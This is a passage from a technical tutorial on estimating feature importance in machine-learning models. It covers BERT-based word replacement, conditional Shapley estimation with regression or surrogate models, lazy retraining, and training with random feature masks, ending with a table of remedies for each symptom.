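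For text, a language model can supply the replacements. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, objected to the usual practice of replacing a word with a padding symbol, whose number in the vocabulary is zero. This produces sentences unlike those the classifier learned from, and in their examples it often gave high importance to punctuation. They instead hid the word and used BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to get a probability for each possible replacement. They then ran the classifier with each candidate and averaged its outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

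Suppose BERT gives "great" probability 0.5, "good" 0.3 and "terrible" 0.2, and the classifier's probabilities of a positive review with those words are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.05. The weighted average is 0.785. The word's score is the fall in log-odds from the original probability to this average.

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so a full average takes that many classifier calls for each word. Kim and colleagues kept only candidates with a probability above 0.00001 and divided the weighted sum by the total probability of those candidates. Masking two words together takes much more computation, because BERT has to fill one blank separately for each candidate in the other.

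The method was tested on 700 sentences from film reviews. The highest-scoring words, up to 20% of each sentence, were replaced with words sampled from BERT, and the result was measured as the area under the curve of the classifier's probability, where lower is better. The method scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for the padding symbol and 0.517 for a symbol meaning "unknown word". This is weak evidence because the test and the winning method both used BERT. BERT also learned from general text, so its replacements are likely in general English but not necessarily in film reviews.

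Regression can estimate a conditional average without any sampling. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* points out that this works with any regression trained under squared loss to predict the model's output from the visible features. In the running example, regressing x1 + x2 on x2 gives 1.9·x2. The method uses the model's predictions and doesn't need outcomes. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) tested dozens of variants, including boosting, nearest neighbours and neural networks.

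Fitting a separate regression for each set of masked features is impractical when there are many sets. The analyst can instead train a surrogate, a single model that takes the visible values, zeros in place of the masked ones, and a column for each feature showing whether it is visible. With three features, each row of data becomes six training rows, one for each way of masking some but not all of the features. With 20 features, each row would become over a million, so the analyst has to train on a random selection of them.

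*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes surrogates and generative models as the most promising approaches. Generative models learn to produce realistic values for the missing features, and the paper adds that researchers could reuse a good one for a popular data set to explain any model trained on those data. A surrogate has to be retrained for each model.

One can compare these methods without knowing the true conditional average. Of all predictions from the visible features, the conditional average has the smallest mean squared distance from the model's predictions from all the features. The method with the smallest such distance on held-out data is therefore the closest to the conditional average.

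### Refit the model, or retrain it lazily

Refitting deals with a nonzero mean, curvature and dependence all at once. But the result no longer describes the original model.

For neural networks, Gao and colleagues propose a cheaper approximation called lazy retraining. It relies on the fact that a small change in a network's weights changes its output by roughly the gradient times the change. The gradient is the list of rates at which the output responds to each weight. The method has five steps:

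1. Train the network once on all the features.
2. Replace the feature with its mean in every training row and record the network's errors on these rows.
3. Compute the gradient for each of these rows at the trained weights.
4. Use ridge regression to predict the errors from the gradients. The coefficients are the corrections to the weights.
5. Add the corrections to the weights, then measure the loss on test rows in which the feature is also set to its mean.

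In symbols, if e_i is the error on row i and g_i is the gradient, step 4 finds the list of corrections ω that minimises

(1/n)·Σ (e_i − ω·g_i)² + λ·‖ω‖²

where n is the number of training rows and λ is the penalty on large corrections.

In the running example, the model is x1 + x2, and its error after masking x1 is Y − x2 = x1. The gradient is zero for the weight on x1, because that input is now zero, and x2 for the weight on x2. Regressing x1 on x2 gives a correction of 0.9/(1 + λ) to the weight on x2. With no penalty, the new weight is 1.9 and the importance score is 0.19, the same as for refitting. With λ = 0.1, the weight is 1.82 and the score is 0.197. With an enormous penalty, the weight and the score are both about 1, the same as for mean substitution. The penalty therefore determines where lazy retraining falls between mean substitution and refitting.

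Gao and colleagues choose the penalty by cross-validation. In a simulation with four features and 1,000 cases, lazy retraining took 0.6 seconds, including the cross-validation, and full retraining took 7.5 seconds. Both gave confidence intervals with the desired coverage. With 220 ocean temperatures as features, the speedup was smaller, with lazy retraining taking 1.8 seconds and full retraining 3.2. Starting from the trained weights is essential, since the estimates were much less accurate when Gao and colleagues linearised the network around random weights instead.

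They also suggest an even simpler method, which is to start from the original weights, continue ordinary training on the masked data, and stop early. On an image-recognition network, a single training step gave almost the same accuracy as full retraining in a fifth of the time. They have no theoretical guarantee for this version.

Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, extend lazy retraining to yes/no outcomes. They replace the ridge regression in step 4 with a ridge-penalised logistic regression and measure importance by the rise in logistic loss. In one test, a network distinguished handwritten eights from nines, and they removed regions of the image:

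| Method | Importance of the bottom half | Ratio to full retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean substitution | 1.050 | 14 |
| Lazy retraining | 0.129 | 1.7 |
| Full retraining | 0.075 | 1 |

Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so mean substitution was bound to overstate the region's importance. The error was so large that the network with the averaged bottom half did worse than a model that ignores the image and always gives a 50% chance of an eight, which has a logistic loss of 0.69. Full retraining shows that the top half alone is nearly enough to tell the digits apart. For a small square in the lower half, the overstatement was smaller, with ratios of 4.1 for mean substitution and 1.07 for lazy retraining.

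Singh and colleagues also simulated ten features, one of which had no effect on the outcome. At a 5% significance level, their test selected that feature in 5.9% of runs with a linear rule and 4.7% with a nonlinear one. All ten features were independent, so these simulations don't show how well the test works when features are correlated.

Lazy fitting is less certain to save time for yes/no outcomes. In the image test, the final lazy fit took about 4.5 seconds and full retraining took 11 to 25 seconds. But choosing the penalty required 30 more lazy fits. If each took as long as the final one, the total would be about 140 seconds, and full retraining would be faster for this small network. Singh and colleagues suggest starting each fit from an earlier solution to save time.

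The theory covers only fully connected networks with few weights relative to the number of cases. Large data sets are also a problem, because solving the regression exactly requires a matrix with a row and a column for every case. For 500,000 people, that matrix would take up about 2 terabytes.

### Train the model to expect missing features

An analyst who hasn't trained the network yet can instead train it to predict from incomplete inputs. This involves replacing a random set of features in each training row with zeros and adding a column for each feature that shows whether it is hidden.

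Under squared loss, the best prediction for a given set of visible features is the average outcome among training rows with that set visible and those values. If the choice of what to hide doesn't depend on the data, this average is

E[Y | visible features]

which is the refit target. Zero no longer acts as a measurement. It only fills the cell, and the extra column marks the value as missing. Any other constant would do equally well in principle, so the feature doesn't need centring.

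If the procedure instead hid high incomes more often than low ones, the fact that an income was hidden would suggest that it was high, and the network would learn to use that clue.

Researchers trained models on randomly deleted features before anyone used the technique for this kind of explanation. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) wanted classifiers that still worked when a sensor failed or a feature took too long to compute. For linear models with squared loss, they derived a formula for the best weights over infinitely many random deletions, without generating copies of the data with features deleted. Their classifiers performed better when features were missing, but the inputs had no columns to mark a feature as missing.

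Without those columns, a linear model has to use the same weights whether or not a feature is hidden. If training hides each feature half the time in the running example, the best weights are 1.31 on both x1 and x2. The correct weights are 1 when both features are visible and 1.9 when only one is, so the model is wrong in both cases. Its squared error on complete inputs rises from 0 to 0.37. Adding the columns to a linear model doesn't fix this, because the slope on x2 has to change when x1 is hidden. The linear model also needs products of the columns and the features as inputs, or it can be replaced with a network that can learn those products.

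Centring still matters without the extra columns. Many implementations multiply the visible features to compensate for the hidden ones. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* proves that in linear regression, masking with this rescaling is equivalent to adding a penalty on each squared weight, proportional to the feature's variance plus its squared mean. For heights with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the penalty is 290 times as large as after centring.

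Zero is ambiguous whenever it is also a real value of the feature. Suppose 30% of patients have diabetes, which adds 10 points to a risk score, and training hides the diabetes column half the time. Without the extra column, the model receives a zero both for patients who don't have diabetes and for patients whose status is hidden. It can at best add 1.8 points for both groups, although the correct additions are 0 and 3. Replacing hidden values with a number that never occurs in the data, such as −1, also removes the ambiguity if the model is flexible enough to treat that number separately.

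Training with masks takes only one training run, but the network has to learn many prediction tasks. In experiments without columns to mark missing values, *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* found that predictions generally got worse as training hid more features. An analyst should therefore compare the model's accuracy on complete inputs with that of a model trained without masks. The explanation describes only the model trained with masks, so it's useful mainly if people will use that model. To explain an existing model, one should train a surrogate on its predictions instead.

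### Remedies by symptom

| Symptom | Remedy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The feature's mean isn't zero | Put in the mean | One pass over the data |
| The sampling check shows a gap that matters for the score | Average over the feature's values | K model calls per case |
| Other features predict the masked one, and the target is the conditional average | Sample values that fit the other features, or regress the model's predictions on them | One extra model, plus K calls per case if sampling |
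| The question is how much accuracy is lost without the feature | Refit without it | One training run per feature |
| Refitting a neural network takes too long | Lazy retraining | One penalised regression per feature, plus the choice of penalty |
| There are too many sets of features to refit | Train once with random masks and columns that mark them | One harder training run, possibly with lower accuracy |
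| A model trained with masks confuses "zero" with "missing" | Add a column that marks missing values | A new training run |
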